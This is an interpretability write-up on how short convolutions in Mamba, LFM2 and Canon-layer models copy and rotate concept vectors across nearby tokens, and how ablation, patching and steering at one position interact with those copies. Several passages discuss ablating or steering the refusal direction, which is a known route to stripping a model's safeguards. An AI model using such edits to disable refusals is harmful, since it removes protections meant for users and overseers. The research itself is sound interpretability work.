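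The residual link in most Canon layers keeps more of the concept vector at its original position, because it adds 1 to every weight at lag 0. In the example, it increases the copy at $t$ from $(6,\ 4)$ to $(12,\ 12)$, which has length 17, while the other two copies still have lengths 5 and 2. The direction at $t$ also changes less, with a cosine similarity to $v$ of 0.99 instead of 0.94. Training could still undo this by making $w_0$ strongly negative.

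"Shift" also describes only the output of the convolution. The residual vector at $t$ still contains the concept.

### How rotated copies tell the lags apart

It may seem odd that a model would scramble a concept's direction when it could pass on a faint copy of the same vector. But if every channel had the same weight, later layers couldn't easily tell which token a concept came from. Allen-Zhu gives an example of such a convolution:

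$$h'_t = h_t + 0.4\,h_{t-1} + 0.2\,h_{t-2} + 0.1\,h_{t-3}$$

Here a concept adds $4v$ if it has strength 4 on the current token, 10 on the previous token, or 20 two tokens back. If $v$ stands for negation, a later layer can't distinguish a weakly negated current word from a strongly negated previous one from this component alone.

Allen-Zhu remarks that simple scalar weights like these can degrade performance, and explains that fixed orthogonal directions give each position an "ID". In the two-channel example, the copies at lags 0 and 1, $(6,\ 4)$ and $(3,\ -4)$, have a cosine similarity of only 0.06, so a later layer that reads along the lag-0 copy's direction gets 7.2 if the concept is on the current token and 0.3 if it is on the previous one. Two channels allow only two perpendicular directions, so the copy at lag 2 overlaps with both of the others. This is much less of a problem with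 thousands of channels.

The ID isn't foolproof. If the token at $t+1$ itself carried the vector $(3,\ -8)$, $w_0$ would turn it into $(3,\ -4)$, the same as the copy of our concept from position $t$. If no lag-0 weight is zero, some vector on the current token will always produce the same output as a concept on the previous one. With scalar weights, that vector is the same concept at a lower strength, which will occur all the time. Separate weights for each channel make it a different vector, which the model can learn not to use for anything else.

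Some of Allen-Zhu's other results support this explanation. He trained transformers without any position encoding, which normally do very badly on his artificial tasks. With Canon layers, they matched transformers that use RoPE on most tasks and did slightly better at following long chains of links. They were weaker only at the nested grammar, where distances between far-apart tokens matter more. He concludes that Canon layers can do much of what RoPE does to locate nearby tokens. Using convolutions only in the first block helped even less without position encoding than with RoPE, and he infers that every layer has to locate nearby tokens again. Canon layers with fixed random weights also helped, and random taps produce nearly perpendicular copies without any training.

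But a model can do some things without rotated copies. A one-layer transformer learned recall with Olsson and colleagues' smeared keys, which used one weight for all the channels of an attention head. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu found that models using plain averages over the last few tokens did better on grammar tasks than a GPT-2 with absolute position embeddings, and came close to one with RoPE. Those averages had value and projection matrices around them, which Canon layers don't, so the models had other ways to distinguish different windows. Rotation probably helps a model keep track of order among neighbouring tokens, but it seems less likely to account for most of what the convolutions do.

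### What breaks the linear picture

The derivation is exact for the convolution itself. In a full model, other operations before and after it change the copies.

Mamba and Gated DeltaNet apply SiLU to the convolution's output. If nothing else is present and there is no bias, SiLU changes the copy at $t+1$ from $(3,\ -4)$ to about $(2.86,\ -0.07)$. This nearly removes the negative entry and changes the component along $v$ from −1.4 to +1.7, so the same probe would now indicate that the concept is present.

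Other tokens normally contribute to the same channels, and SiLU acts on the total. If they add 6 to the first channel at $t+1$, the concept's contribution of 3 raises the output by 3.01. If they add −6, the same contribution lowers the output by 0.13. The size and direction of a copy after SiLU therefore depend on the words around it, and a direction estimated by difference-in-means at $t+1$ is an average over the words in the prompts. Canon layers normally have no SiLU, so the linear result holds exactly up to the next operation in the block. Allen-Zhu saw no noticeable benefit from adding SiLU to Canon layers in transformers.

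**Gates.** In LFM2, the block multiplies by $B$ before the convolution and by $C$ after it. If $v$ is the concept's direction in $\tilde{h}$, and the gates keep fixed values, the copy that goes into the output projection at $t+j$ is

$$c\,(C_{t+j} \odot w_j \odot B_t \odot v)$$

Suppose $B_t = (1,\ 1)$ in the two-channel example. If the following token has $C_{t+1} = (1,\ 0)$, the copy there is $(3,\ 0)$ and its component along $v$ is 1.8. If a different token follows, with $C_{t+1} = (0,\ 1)$, the copy is $(0,\ -4)$ and the component is −3.2. The same weights in LFM2 can therefore make a concept stay, shift or smear, depending on the sentence.

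The gates don't actually keep fixed values either, because the model computes $B_t$ from the same input that contains the concept. If adding the concept changes $\tilde{h}_t$ by $c\,v$ and $B_t$ by $c\,b$, their product changes by

$$c\,(B_t \odot v + b \odot \tilde{h}_t) + c^2\,(b \odot v)$$

For a large $c$ the squared term dominates, and doubling the concept's strength can nearly quadruple the copy.

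Most of these blocks normalise their input, which limits that growth. Suppose a concept with strength 10 is perpendicular to the rest of a residual vector, which also has length 10. After the vector is normalised to length 1, each part has length 0.71. If the concept's strength doubles to 20, its normalised length rises only to 0.89, while that of the rest falls to 0.45. A strong concept therefore weakens everything else that enters the block at the same position, including what the convolution passes on to the next tokens.

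**Projections.** A researcher usually finds $v$ in the residual stream, but Mamba and LFM2 convolve a projection of the residual vector, and then project the result back. Leaving out the nonlinear steps and Mamba's scan, a concept at $t$ adds

$$c\,M_j v, \qquad M_j = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}(w_j)\,W_{\text{in}}$$

to the residual stream at $t+j$, where $\mathrm{diag}(w_j)$ is the matrix with the tap's weights on its diagonal, and $W_{\text{in}}$ is the part of the input projection that feeds the convolution. Even a scalar tap would now produce a rotated copy, since $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ generally turns $v$. It would turn it the same way at every lag, though, so the projections alone can't show which token a concept came from. Canon-A acts on the normalised residual vector with no projection in front, which makes it the closest real counterpart to the two-channel example.

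Mamba's scan then carries each copy further forward, so the limit of $K$ positions applies to the convolution's output but not to the block's.

A concept can spread to the next position even in a model without a short convolution. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports that the model's two-token update and learned, input-independent biases together make the short convolution and its activation function unnecessary. With this update, a concept at $t$ still enters the state at both $t$ and $t+1$. The paper also suggests that the biases may act somewhat like a convolution.

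### The reach of stacked convolutions

One convolution with $k$ taps combines the current token with the $k-1$ before it. A second convolution on top can use an output from $k-1$ positions back, which already contains content from another $k-1$ positions earlier. Each further convolution extends the range by the same amount, so a stack of $n$ convolutions covers at most

$$1 + n(k-1)$$

tokens, including the current one.

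| Model | Convolutions in a row ($n$) | Taps ($k$) | Maximum reach in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2 350M, 700M and 1.2B | 10 | 3 | 21 |
| LFM2 8.3B mixture-of-experts | 18 | 3 | 37 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 22 | 3 | 45 |
| Mamba with 48 layers | 48 | 4 | 145 |
| 12-layer transformer with Canon-ABCD | 48 | 4 | 145 |

The last row counts four convolutions per layer, since content can pass through all four Canon points of a layer one after the other.

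The nominal figure is too high for at least one Mamba model. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that the lag-3 weights in Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers, are always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code. With only three working taps, the maximum reach is 97 tokens. The lag-3 weights of other Mamba models are worth checking before relying on the nominal window.

These limits apply to the convolutions alone. The attention layers in LFM2 and the scan in Mamba can bring in content from any earlier token, including copies that a convolution has already moved. In a harder version of Allen-Zhu's link-following task, each link takes up 10 to 14 tokens, far more than a single four-token window. A plain transformer failed the task completely, while the same transformer with Canon-ABCD followed 16 links with high accuracy. By his account, the convolutions gather each multi-token name into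 a form that attention can use. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gathering happened through stacked convolutions and how much through attention.

### Why the effective reach is shorter

A token at the far edge of the window can influence the output by only one path, in which every convolution uses its longest lag. The smaller LFM2 models have ten convolutions with three taps each, which gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible paths. Of these, 8,953 reach back 10 positions and only one reaches back the full 20. If all taps had equal weights, the token 10 positions back would get about 15% of the total weight, and the token 20 back would get less than 0.002%.

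Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked this out for image networks. They measured a pixel's influence by how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly, and showed that influence across the window approaches a bell curve as layers accumulate. With equal weights, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

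This width grows with the square root of $n$, so four times as many convolutions only double it. The maximum reach grows in proportion to $n$. The formula gives a width of 2.6 positions for ten LFM2 convolutions and 7.7 for 48 Mamba convolutions with four taps.

For language models, the centre of the curve matters as well as its width. An image network's window extends equally in all directions, so the curve is centred on the pixel itself, but a causal window extends only backwards, which puts the centre $n$ times the average lag of the taps positions back. With equal weights, ten LFM2 convolutions would be most sensitive to the token 10 positions back and hardly sensitive to the current one, which would be a strange way to model language. If the taps had weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the centre would be 2.5 positions back and the standard deviation 1.7.

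The residual stream brings the centre even closer, because content can skip any block. In their *Supplementary Material for Understanding the Effective Receptive Field* (2016), Luo and colleagues note that $D$ residual blocks offer $2^D$ combinations of skipping and passing through, and that the most common ones pass through about half of the blocks. They estimate that the curve for these paths is narrower by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ than the curve for a path through every block. In a causal stack, skipping mainly moves the centre. If skipping and passing through have equal weight in each of ten blocks, and the taps have equal weights, the centre moves from 10 to 5 positions back, while the standard deviation only falls from 2.6 to 2.4.

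MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* makes a similar argument about attention over a short window but reaches a stronger conclusion. It argues that the effective reach stays at around one window however many layers are stacked, because information becomes diluted and the residual connections make distant influence decay exponentially. Which estimate is closer for short convolutions probably depends on how large each block's output is compared with the residual vector it is added to. If the outputs are small, each additional hop shrinks the signal by a large factor, and few concepts will travel further than one or two windows.

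Neither argument sets a hard limit on trained models. The proof by Luo and colleagues assumes a linear network with the same positive weights in every layer. However, their experiments with random weights and with ReLU, an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, gave similar curves when averaged over many runs. They also observed that the effective window of some image networks grows during training. A language model could learn taps that shift one concept by the full window in each layer, and that concept would then reach the far edge with most of its strength.

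*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) compares how much each earlier token influences the last one in Mamba and in Pythia, a family of transformers. Influence in Mamba was concentrated on the nearest tokens and, over short distances, fell exponentially faster than in Pythia, where tokens at the beginning and end of the text had the most influence. One would expect this pattern from a stack of short convolutions, but the scan also fades old content. The comparison covers the whole model, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

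## What an edit at one position changes and what it leaves in place

Whether a single-position edit works in a model with short convolutions depends largely on where in the block one applies it. The convolution copies a concept at position $t$ to each of the $K$ positions from $t$ to $t+K-1$. Editing position $t$ before the convolution can prevent all $K$ copies, while an edit after it affects only the copy at the edited position, and even there ablation usually leaves part of the concept behind.

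### Four places to edit

The formulas for a Mamba block determine how far an edit at position $t$ reaches:

| Place of the edit | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the block | All $K$ copies this block makes, its gate at $t$, and the stream at $t$ for all later blocks | Copies that earlier blocks added at later positions |
| Convolution input | All $K$ copies, and what the scan builds from them | The stream and the gate at $t$ |
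| Convolution output | The copy at $t$, and what the scan carries forward from it | The copies at $t+1$ to $t+K-1$ |
| Block output | What this block adds to the stream at $t$ | The concept already in the stream at $t$, and this block's outputs at later positions |

An edit to the residual stream reaches furthest, because the gate, the convolution and every later block all receive the edited vector. In the software that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used for Mamba-370M, changing the value that enters a layer also changed the stream itself, so they had to clone the value before patching the input of just one layer. Without the clone, an edit intended for one block also changes the input to later blocks.

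Ablating a concept in the stream also strengthens everything else that enters the block from position $t$, because ablation shortens the vector and the block then normalises it. If the concept and the rest of the vector are perpendicular and equally long, the increase is 41%.

An edit to the convolution's input at position $t$ comes after Mamba's input projection, which changes the direction that represents the concept. The experimenter therefore has to estimate that direction at the convolution's input rather than in the residual stream. The scan comes after the convolution, so everything it receives from $t$ has been edited. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso relied on this ordering to stop whole layers from passing task-relevant information between tokens. They replaced the convolution's input at every position with activations from a corrupted prompt, and didn't have to change the scan.

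In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) edited the same place at single tokens in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. They replaced one token's convolution input with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in about ten neighbouring layers at a time. The convolution, its activation function and the scan together made it difficult to cut the link between one particular pair of tokens, as researchers do with attention. The replacement blocks what the token sends to all later tokens through those layers. It also changes the block's output at the token's own position, because the lag-0 copy goes through the same convolution.

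Gated DeltaNet convolves queries, keys and values separately, so ablating a concept in the values leaves it in the keys.

An edit to the convolution output at $t$ changes one copy from each of the last $K$ tokens, because these copies all arrive at that position. If the convolution shifts the concept to $t+1$, the edit misses most of it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also isolated one copy from one token by patching the product of one tap and one earlier vector, $w_j \odot u_{t-j}$, at a single position.

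Ablating the block output at $t$ removes only what the block adds. If the stream already has a component of 10 along $v$ and the block adds 3, the 10 remains. The block output can still be a good place to estimate a direction. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) preferred it to the summed stream for estimating the refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba-7B (*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*).

### When ablation removes a copy

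In the two-channel example, the concept enters at $t$ as $(6,\ 8)$, and the convolution turns it into $(6,\ 4)$, $(3,\ -4)$ and $(0,\ 2)$. Ablating $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ at position $t$ before the convolution removes $(6,\ 8)$ completely, so none of the three copies appears.

Ablating $v$ after the convolution works much less well. Even if we do it at all positions, it leaves

$$(1.92,\ -1.44), \qquad (3.84,\ -2.88), \qquad (-0.96,\ 0.72)$$

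with lengths of 2.4, 4.8 and 1.2. All three are perpendicular to $v$, so a probe for $v$ reads zero everywhere and the ablation seems to have worked. But a later layer could still detect the concept, most easily at $t+1$, where 96% of the copy's length remains.

We can prove when this happens. Ablation subtracts the copy's component along $v$, which is $c\,m_j$, where $m_j$ is the average weight of tap $j$ over the concept's channels. The remainder is

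$$c\,(w_j \odot v) - c\,m_j\,v, \qquad \text{with entries} \quad c\,(w_{j,i} - m_j)\,v_i$$

The remainder is zero if and only if $w_{j,i} = m_j$ in every channel where $v_i$ isn't zero. Since $m_j$ is the average of the weights in those channels, this happens only when the weights are all equal. So ablation after the convolution removes the lag-$j$ copy if and only if $w_j$ is constant over the channels that $v$ uses. Otherwise it leaves a vector of length $c\,s_j$, where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of those weights.

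A concept that occupies a single channel always meets this condition, but one spread over thousands of channels would meet it exactly only by coincidence. The remainder is still small if the weights vary little. We would have to measure trained models to know how much the weights vary for real concepts.

Stronger ablation doesn't help. *Centered Ablation* (2026) gives the length of a vector $h$ after ablation with strength $s$, where $s = 1$ removes exactly the component along $v$:

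$$\lVert h' \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2\,\big(1 - s(2-s)\,\kappa^2\big)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the cosine similarity between $h$ and $v$. The factor $s(2-s)$ is largest at $s = 1$, so the edited vector is shortest at that strength. At $s = 2$, the component along $v$ changes sign and the vector has its original length.

Activation patching avoids the problem because it replaces the whole vector, whatever the tap weights are. In Mamba, the ablation result holds only between the convolution and SiLU. After SiLU, the copy's direction depends on the surrounding words, so no single direction can be ablated to remove it in every sentence.

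### How a convolution can bring the direction back

The convolution's output can have a component along $v$ even when $v$ is ablated from its input. The vector $(8,\ -6)$ is perpendicular to $v$, so the ablation leaves it unchanged. The convolution turns it into $(8,\ -3)$, $(4,\ 3)$ and $(0,\ -1.5)$, whose components along $v$ are 2.4, 4.8 and −1.2.

Apart from the sign, these are the same numbers as the lengths left over after ablation. The reason is that for any vector $u$ perpendicular to $v$,

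$$v \cdot (w_j \odot u) \;=\; \sum_i w_{j,i}\,v_i\,u_i \;=\; u \cdot (w_j \odot v)$$

so a tap turns $u$ into $v$ exactly as much as it turns $v$ into $u$. The same condition therefore rules out both problems. If later layers respond to $v$ at this point, they will behave as if the concept were present. If they don't, the only harm is a false alarm from the probe.

The weight edit that Arditi and colleagues used projects the direction $v$ out of every matrix whose output is added to the residual stream. In Mamba, those are the embedding matrix and each block's $W_{\text{out}}$. The convolution comes before $W_{\text{out}}$, so the edit would still keep $v$ out of the stream.

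In Inkling and Marin 535B-A23B, however, a convolution acts on the block's output just before it is added to the stream. The convolution could recreate $v$ after the weight edit has removed it, and the edit would then no longer be equivalent to ablating the stream. We can't build the projection into the taps either, because the projection mixes channels and the taps don't. One would have to ablate after the convolution while the model runs. This is a prediction from the algebra, since Arditi and colleagues tested only transformers without such convolutions.

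### Steering

Steering at one position spreads in the same way. Adding $5v = (3,\ 4)$ at $t$ before the convolution changes its output by

$$(3,\ 2), \qquad (1.5,\ -2), \qquad (0,\ 1)$$

at $t$, $t+1$ and $t+2$, with components along $v$ of 3.4, −0.7 and 0.8. The token at $t+1$ gets a substantial push, with length 2.5, that points slightly away from $v$. In general, the change at $t+j$ is $\alpha\,(w_j \odot v)$. Adding $5v$ after the convolution changes its output only at $t$, although Mamba's scan will carry some of the change forward.

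The extra copies may help with steering. A concept that occurs naturally at $t$ also reaches the next positions in rotated form, so steering before the convolution gives later layers the pattern they have learned to use. Adding $v$ itself to the convolution's output gives them a vector that may rarely occur there.

Steering at every position produces overlapping copies, as does a concept that is present at every token. In the example, the overlap hardly changes the component along $v$, which is 3.5 instead of 3.4, but with other taps the difference could be large. If all three taps had weights of 1, steering at every position would be three times as strong as steering at one, and if the taps cancelled, it would have almost no effect. A strength that works for steering at every position could therefore be quite wrong for steering at only one.

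There is some evidence that edits after the convolution can change a model's behaviour. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied activations from the scan by 2 or 5 in selected layers and reported an average improvement of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. But in Mamba-130M they selected 668 of 768 subspaces, so the edit there was closer to amplifying most of a layer than to steering a concept.

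### Copies from earlier blocks

An edit before one convolution can't undo what earlier blocks have copied. Suppose two blocks each add the output of the example's convolution directly to the stream, without normalisation or projections. After the first block, the stream contains $(12,\ 12)$ at $t$, $(3,\ -4)$ at $t+1$ and $(0,\ 2)$ at $t+2$.

Ablating $v$ at $t$ before the second block reduces $(12,\ 12)$ to $(1.92,\ -1.44)$ but leaves the other two vectors unchanged, and the second block copies them to later positions. Its lag-1 tap turns the $(3,\ -4)$ at $t+1$ into $(1.5,\ 2)$ at $t+2$. This vector points exactly along $v$ again, with a strength of 2.5, because the second copy reversed the rotation of the first. After the second block, the component along $v$ at $t+2$ is 4.6, compared with 7.3 without the edit. The same edit before the first block would have made this component zero.

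Trained models also move relevant information between tokens in several layers. On a name-completion task, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso searched Mamba-370M for small sets of layers that suffice to carry the necessary information between tokens. Every set included both layer 15 and layer 39, so an edit just before layer 39 probably comes after some of the relevant copying. Their method blocked the convolution and the scan together, so we don't know which one copies the information in layer 15.

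*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) describes experiments that block information from chosen tokens from reaching the last token, over a window of consecutive layers. Blocking tokens in the middle of the sequence had a larger effect when the window was wider. One would expect this if the same information travels through several layers, because blocking only a few of them would leave other routes open.

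### Edits that start during generation

When a model generates text, it processes one new token at a time and reuses stored results for the earlier ones. vLLM, a program for running language models, keeps the last $K-1$ inputs of each convolution in a cache. At every step it combines them with the new input, then drops the oldest and stores the new one. Modular's *causal conv1d update cpu* works similarly.

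If an experimenter switches on an edit at the convolution's input at position $\tau$, the cache still contains inputs from before the edit. The output $i$ steps later is

$$h'_{\tau+i} = \sum_{j=0}^{i} w_j \odot h^{\text{edited}}_{\tau+i-j} \;+\; \sum_{j=i+1}^{K-1} w_j \odot h^{\text{unedited}}_{\tau+i-j}$$

The second sum is empty once $i$ reaches $K-1$, so only the first $K-1$ outputs contain unedited content (three tokens in Mamba and two in LFM2). In the two-channel example, suppose the concept is present with strength 10 at every token and we ablate it from $\tau$ onward. The concept's contribution to the output changes from $(9,\ 2)$ before the edit to $(3,\ -2)$ at $\tau$, $(0,\ 2)$ at $\tau+1$, and zero at $\tau+2$.

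A steering vector added only at the last token of the prompt stays in the convolution cache after the edit is switched off, while the model processes the first $K-1$ tokens of its reply.

The delay can be longer with several blocks, because each block has its own cache and leftovers from one block can enter the cache of the next. Through the convolutions alone, $n$ blocks can delay the full effect by up to $n(K-1)$ tokens. That is 20 tokens in the 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2, although the last traces would usually be faint.

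The exact place of the edit also determines whether it enters the cache. For gated short convolutions like those in LFM2, vLLM caches the product of the gate $B$ and the content vector. An edit in the residual stream changes this product and so enters the cache, but an edit to the second gate, $C$, or to the block output never enters that block's cache.

The convolution cache loses unedited content sooner than the models' other stores do. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet also keep a recurrent state, which vLLM stores separately and which may retain unedited content for much longer. Attention layers store keys and values for every earlier token. So in most of these models, waiting a few tokens doesn't make a late edit equivalent to one that was active from the start.

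The safest solution is to process the prompt a second time with the edit switched on. One can also ablate the concept in the $K-1$ cached vectors, because the cache stores each token's input separately. In vLLM, code that does this must check which of two supported layouts the cache uses. The recurrent state blends all earlier tokens, so it cannot be corrected as simply.

Prefix caching can cause the same problem without the experimenter noticing. It saves the model's state after a piece of text and reuses that state when another request begins with the same text. If the unedited baseline runs first, the edited run may start from the baseline's state.

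### Remedies and their costs

We compare the edits in the two-channel example by how much of each copy they leave at the convolution's output. "Patch" here means replacing the whole vector with one from a run without the concept.

| Edit | Length left at $t$ | At $t+1$ | At $t+2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ablate $v$ after the convolution, at $t$ | 2.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ablate $v$ after the convolution, at all positions | 2.4 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
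| Patch after the convolution, at $t$ | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Patch after the convolution, at $t$ to $t+2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate each copy along its own direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate $v$ before the convolution, at $t$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three edits all work in the example, but they have different costs in a full model.

Ablating a concept before the convolution requires only one direction and one position. But to prevent copies from every block, the edit must come before the first block that copies the concept, where the concept may not exist yet. For example, the model has to combine several words before it can represent a request as harmful. A direction estimated in layer 15 also may not represent the concept in layer 2.

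Later layers can also compensate for an early edit. Sharma and colleagues suggest this happened in Mamba-2.8b when they blocked the last token of a subject's name in very early layers. For transformers, Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components restored about 70% of the lost effect. A small effect from an early edit therefore doesn't show that the position is unimportant.

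A more thorough version ablates $v$ at position $t$ after the embedding and again after every block. The stream at $t$ then never contains $v$, so no block can copy it from there. This assumes that $v$ is the right direction in every layer, and it would miss a concept that a block computes and spreads internally. Canon-D makes such spreading possible because it convolves the MLP's hidden vector.

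**Patching a window** removes every copy, whatever the tap values, but it also replaces content from other tokens. With three taps, the window from $t$ to $t+2$ contains nine products of a tap and a token, and only three of them come from token $t$. With four taps, the window extends to $t+3$ and four of the 16 products come from token $t$. Using clean and corrupted prompts that differ in a single token reduces the problem. In the first layer, the other products are then the same in both runs, so replacing them changes nothing. In later layers, the neighbouring vectors will also differ.

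The window also has to grow with depth to cover copies from earlier blocks. The 39 convolutions before layer 39 of Mamba-370M, each with three working taps, could have spread a token's content over 79 positions. The prompts in the name-completion task are only about 20 tokens long, so a window covering every possible copy would extend to the end of the prompt and give little information about position. A smaller window would probably catch most of the effect, but one would have to test several sizes.

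One can ablate a separate direction for each lag. At $t+1$ in the example, this would be $(0.6,\ -0.8)$ instead of $v$. This method needs $K$ directions for each convolution, and one has to know where the concept entered. If it could have entered at any position, one has to ablate all $K$ directions at every position, which removes more unrelated content. After SiLU or a gate, each direction can only be an average over many prompts.

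The closest published test is the name-swapping experiment by Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, which used average activations from the position just after each name. It supports the idea for one lag in one layer of Mamba-370M.

One can also ablate $v$ in the embedding and in every block output, at all positions. This keeps $v$ out of the residual stream whatever the taps are, as long as the edit comes after any convolution at the end of the block. The edit has to begin at the embedding, because starting at layer 10 would leave in place the component along $v$ that the embedding and earlier layers have already added to the stream.

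Arditi and colleagues showed that the equivalent edit works for refusal in 13 transformers, but such a broad intervention can damage the model. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that directional ablation made Hermes Eagle, a chat model based on RWKV v5, produce nonsense. The paper explains that removing the component isn't guaranteed to leave a meaningful activation. This could happen in any architecture, so RWKV's token shift need not be the cause. Editing every block output is reasonable for controlling a model's behaviour, but it can't show at which position the model stored the concept.

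## Where names and recalled pairs are stored in Mamba and hybrid models

Anyone who edits a concept after a short convolution has to know which of its copies the model uses. Two 2024 studies traced this in trained Mamba models, one using sentences with several names and the other using repeated pairs of tokens. Both found that the scan takes in a token's content one position after the token itself, and neither team could explain why. Their models have only 370 and 130 million parameters. Later experiments cover other small models and hybrids of up to 35 billion parameters, where the pattern looks different.

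### Names in Mamba-370M

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso gave Mamba-370M short prompts containing several names. In one, three friends called Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the text breaks off after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The next word should be "Lucas". The model gets about 96% of such prompts right. They corrupted each prompt by replacing every occurrence of one name so that the correct answer changed. For example, replacing "Lucas" with "John" changes the answer to "John".

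Patching the input of a single layer at a single position had the largest effects in layers 0 and 39 (of 48, counting from 0). Deleting a whole layer's output also did the most damage in these two, although the model could lose about half of its layers with little effect on accuracy. Layer 0 seems to work mostly on each token separately, because 82% of the minimal sets of layers that carry information between tokens didn't include it. Layer 39 was in all of these sets, and the search always added it first.

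Each token's contribution to the recurrent state in layer 39 was compared with the state at later tokens. The contributions that stood out came from the token after each name rather than the name itself. Either an earlier layer had already moved information about the names to the next token, or layer 39's own convolution was doing so.

Patching one tap at a time can show whether layer 39 or an earlier layer moves the name to the next position. If an earlier layer had moved it, the name would already be at that position and would pass through layer 39's lag-0 tap, whereas if layer 39 moves it, the name passes through the lag-1 tap, which reads from the previous position. Patching the lag-1 tap changed the answer, so layer 39's convolution moves the name. An automated search that prunes unnecessary connections also found this shift, and the pruned model still answered 88% of new prompts correctly.

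The same one-token delay also appeared for entities other than names. For names of several tokens, the delayed contribution came from the name's second token. These two observations rest only on similarities between vectors, and the team warns against relying on them too much.

### Swapping one name for another

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then used the delay to edit names. Each sentence has five places where a name occurs. For every name in every place, they averaged the vector that enters the scan one position after the name, over 50 to 100 prompts. They tried replacing this vector with the average for a different name, and also tried subtracting the old name's average and adding the new one's:

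$$c'_{t+1} = c_{t+1} - \bar{c}_{\text{old}} + \bar{c}_{\text{new}}$$

Replacement worked adequately, but subtracting and adding worked better, switching the model's preference to the new name in more than 95% of cases. This is probably because the vector at $t+1$ also contains content from the surrounding words, which replacement overwrites and subtraction mostly leaves in place.

This edit changes the convolution's output at a single position, and it works because that position is the one after the name. The vector at the name's own position was unchanged, so the scan evidently makes little use of the copy there.

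Averages from any of the first three names worked for the other two, even though the first name is followed by a comma, the second by "and" and the third by a verb. SiLU makes each copy depend on its neighbours, so the averages could have worked only with the words they came from. All prompts came from a few sentence templates, so we don't know how well the averages would work in ordinary text.

The fourth and fifth names, which repeat people already mentioned, were much less interchangeable with the first three. Layer 39's convolution can't explain this difference, because the third and fifth names both come after "and". With only three working taps, the convolution at the next position takes in just that word, the name and the verb that follows. An earlier layer must therefore have marked the name as a repetition, so one direction for "Lucas" would probably not cover both his first and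 his second mention.

The output of layer 39 matters almost only at the last token of the prompt. In a pruned version of the model, removing all of layer 39's outgoing connections at every other position lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. The place to edit a name therefore depends on depth. Before layer 39, the name is in the residual stream at its own position. It enters layer 39's scan one position later. After layer 39, the information needed for the answer is at the end of the prompt.

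### Repeated pairs in Mamba-130M

*Towards Universality* mainly studies whether Mamba and transformers learn similar features, but Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba-130M completes a repeated pair. Given a prompt of the form [A][B] … [A], the model should predict [B]. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change spread only along chosen routes through the model. They tested 128 random prompts per condition, with the two [A]s 8 to 128 tokens apart.

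They worked backwards from the end of the process, first replacing the recurrent state just before the second [A] with the state from a prompt that had a different token in place of [B]. In layer 17 (of 24, again counting from 0), this lowered the logit of [B] by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance. A fall of 9 divides a token's odds by about 8,000. In layer 20, the fall was only 0.7 to 2.0. The paper treats the other layers as mostly irrelevant, but replacing the state in layer 12 lowered the logit by about 2 at the two longest distances, so that layer may contribute there.

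To find out which token had written the information into layer 17's state, they patched the scan's input at one position at a time, and then patched the vectors that the convolution combines to produce that input. The table gives the change in the logit of [B] across the five distances.

| Patched in layer 17 | Token that differs | At [A] | At [B] | One position after [B] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan input | [B] | 0.0 | 0.0 | −9.1 to −16.8 |
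| Convolution input | [B] | 0.0 | −9.1 to −15.2 | −0.1 to +0.3 |
| Convolution input | [A] | −8.3 to −11.4 | −1.5 to +0.7 | 0.0 to +0.2 |

Before the convolution, each token's information is at its own position. After the convolution, what the model needs in order to recall [B] is at the position after [B]. If we write $n$ for the token that happens to follow the pair, the scan's input there is

$$c_n = \mathrm{SiLU}\big(b + w_0 \odot u_n + w_1 \odot u_B + w_2 \odot u_A + w_3 \odot u_{\text{before }A}\big)$$

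So the convolution receives [B] through the lag-1 tap and [A] through the lag-2 tap, and merges the pair at an unrelated token.

The last row of the table also rules out the possibility that an earlier layer had copied [A] to the position of [B], as happens in transformers. If it had, changing [A] and patching the convolution's input at [B] should have had a large effect. The effect was small, and in one case slightly positive.

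Wang and colleagues call this delay the "off-by-one" motif. They found it again in an early test with names, where patches to the scan's input mattered only at the token immediately after a name. This agrees with the result for Mamba-370M. The two results aren't fully independent, because the models belong to the same family, but the models differ in size and the teams used different methods.

### Previous-token heads in transformers

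A transformer solves the same recall task with a previous-token head, which copies [A] to the position of [B], and an induction head in a later layer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), these two heads are enough in a small two-layer model, but the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

Previous-token heads are nearly as rigid as convolution taps. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks attention heads by how much their behaviour differs from what one would predict without knowing the context. Three induction heads are in the top twenty, while the previous-token heads that feed them are near the bottom because they always attend one position back, although they could in principle attend elsewhere.

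Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same algorithm, which combines neighbouring tokens, stores them as a key and a value, and looks them up later. But the two architectures store the content at different positions. In a transformer, information about [A] moves one position to join [B], which stays where it is. In Mamba-130M, information about [A] moves two positions and information about [B] moves one, so both end up at the token after [B]. Similarly, GPT-2 small's name mover heads attend to the name itself, while Mamba takes the name from the token after it.

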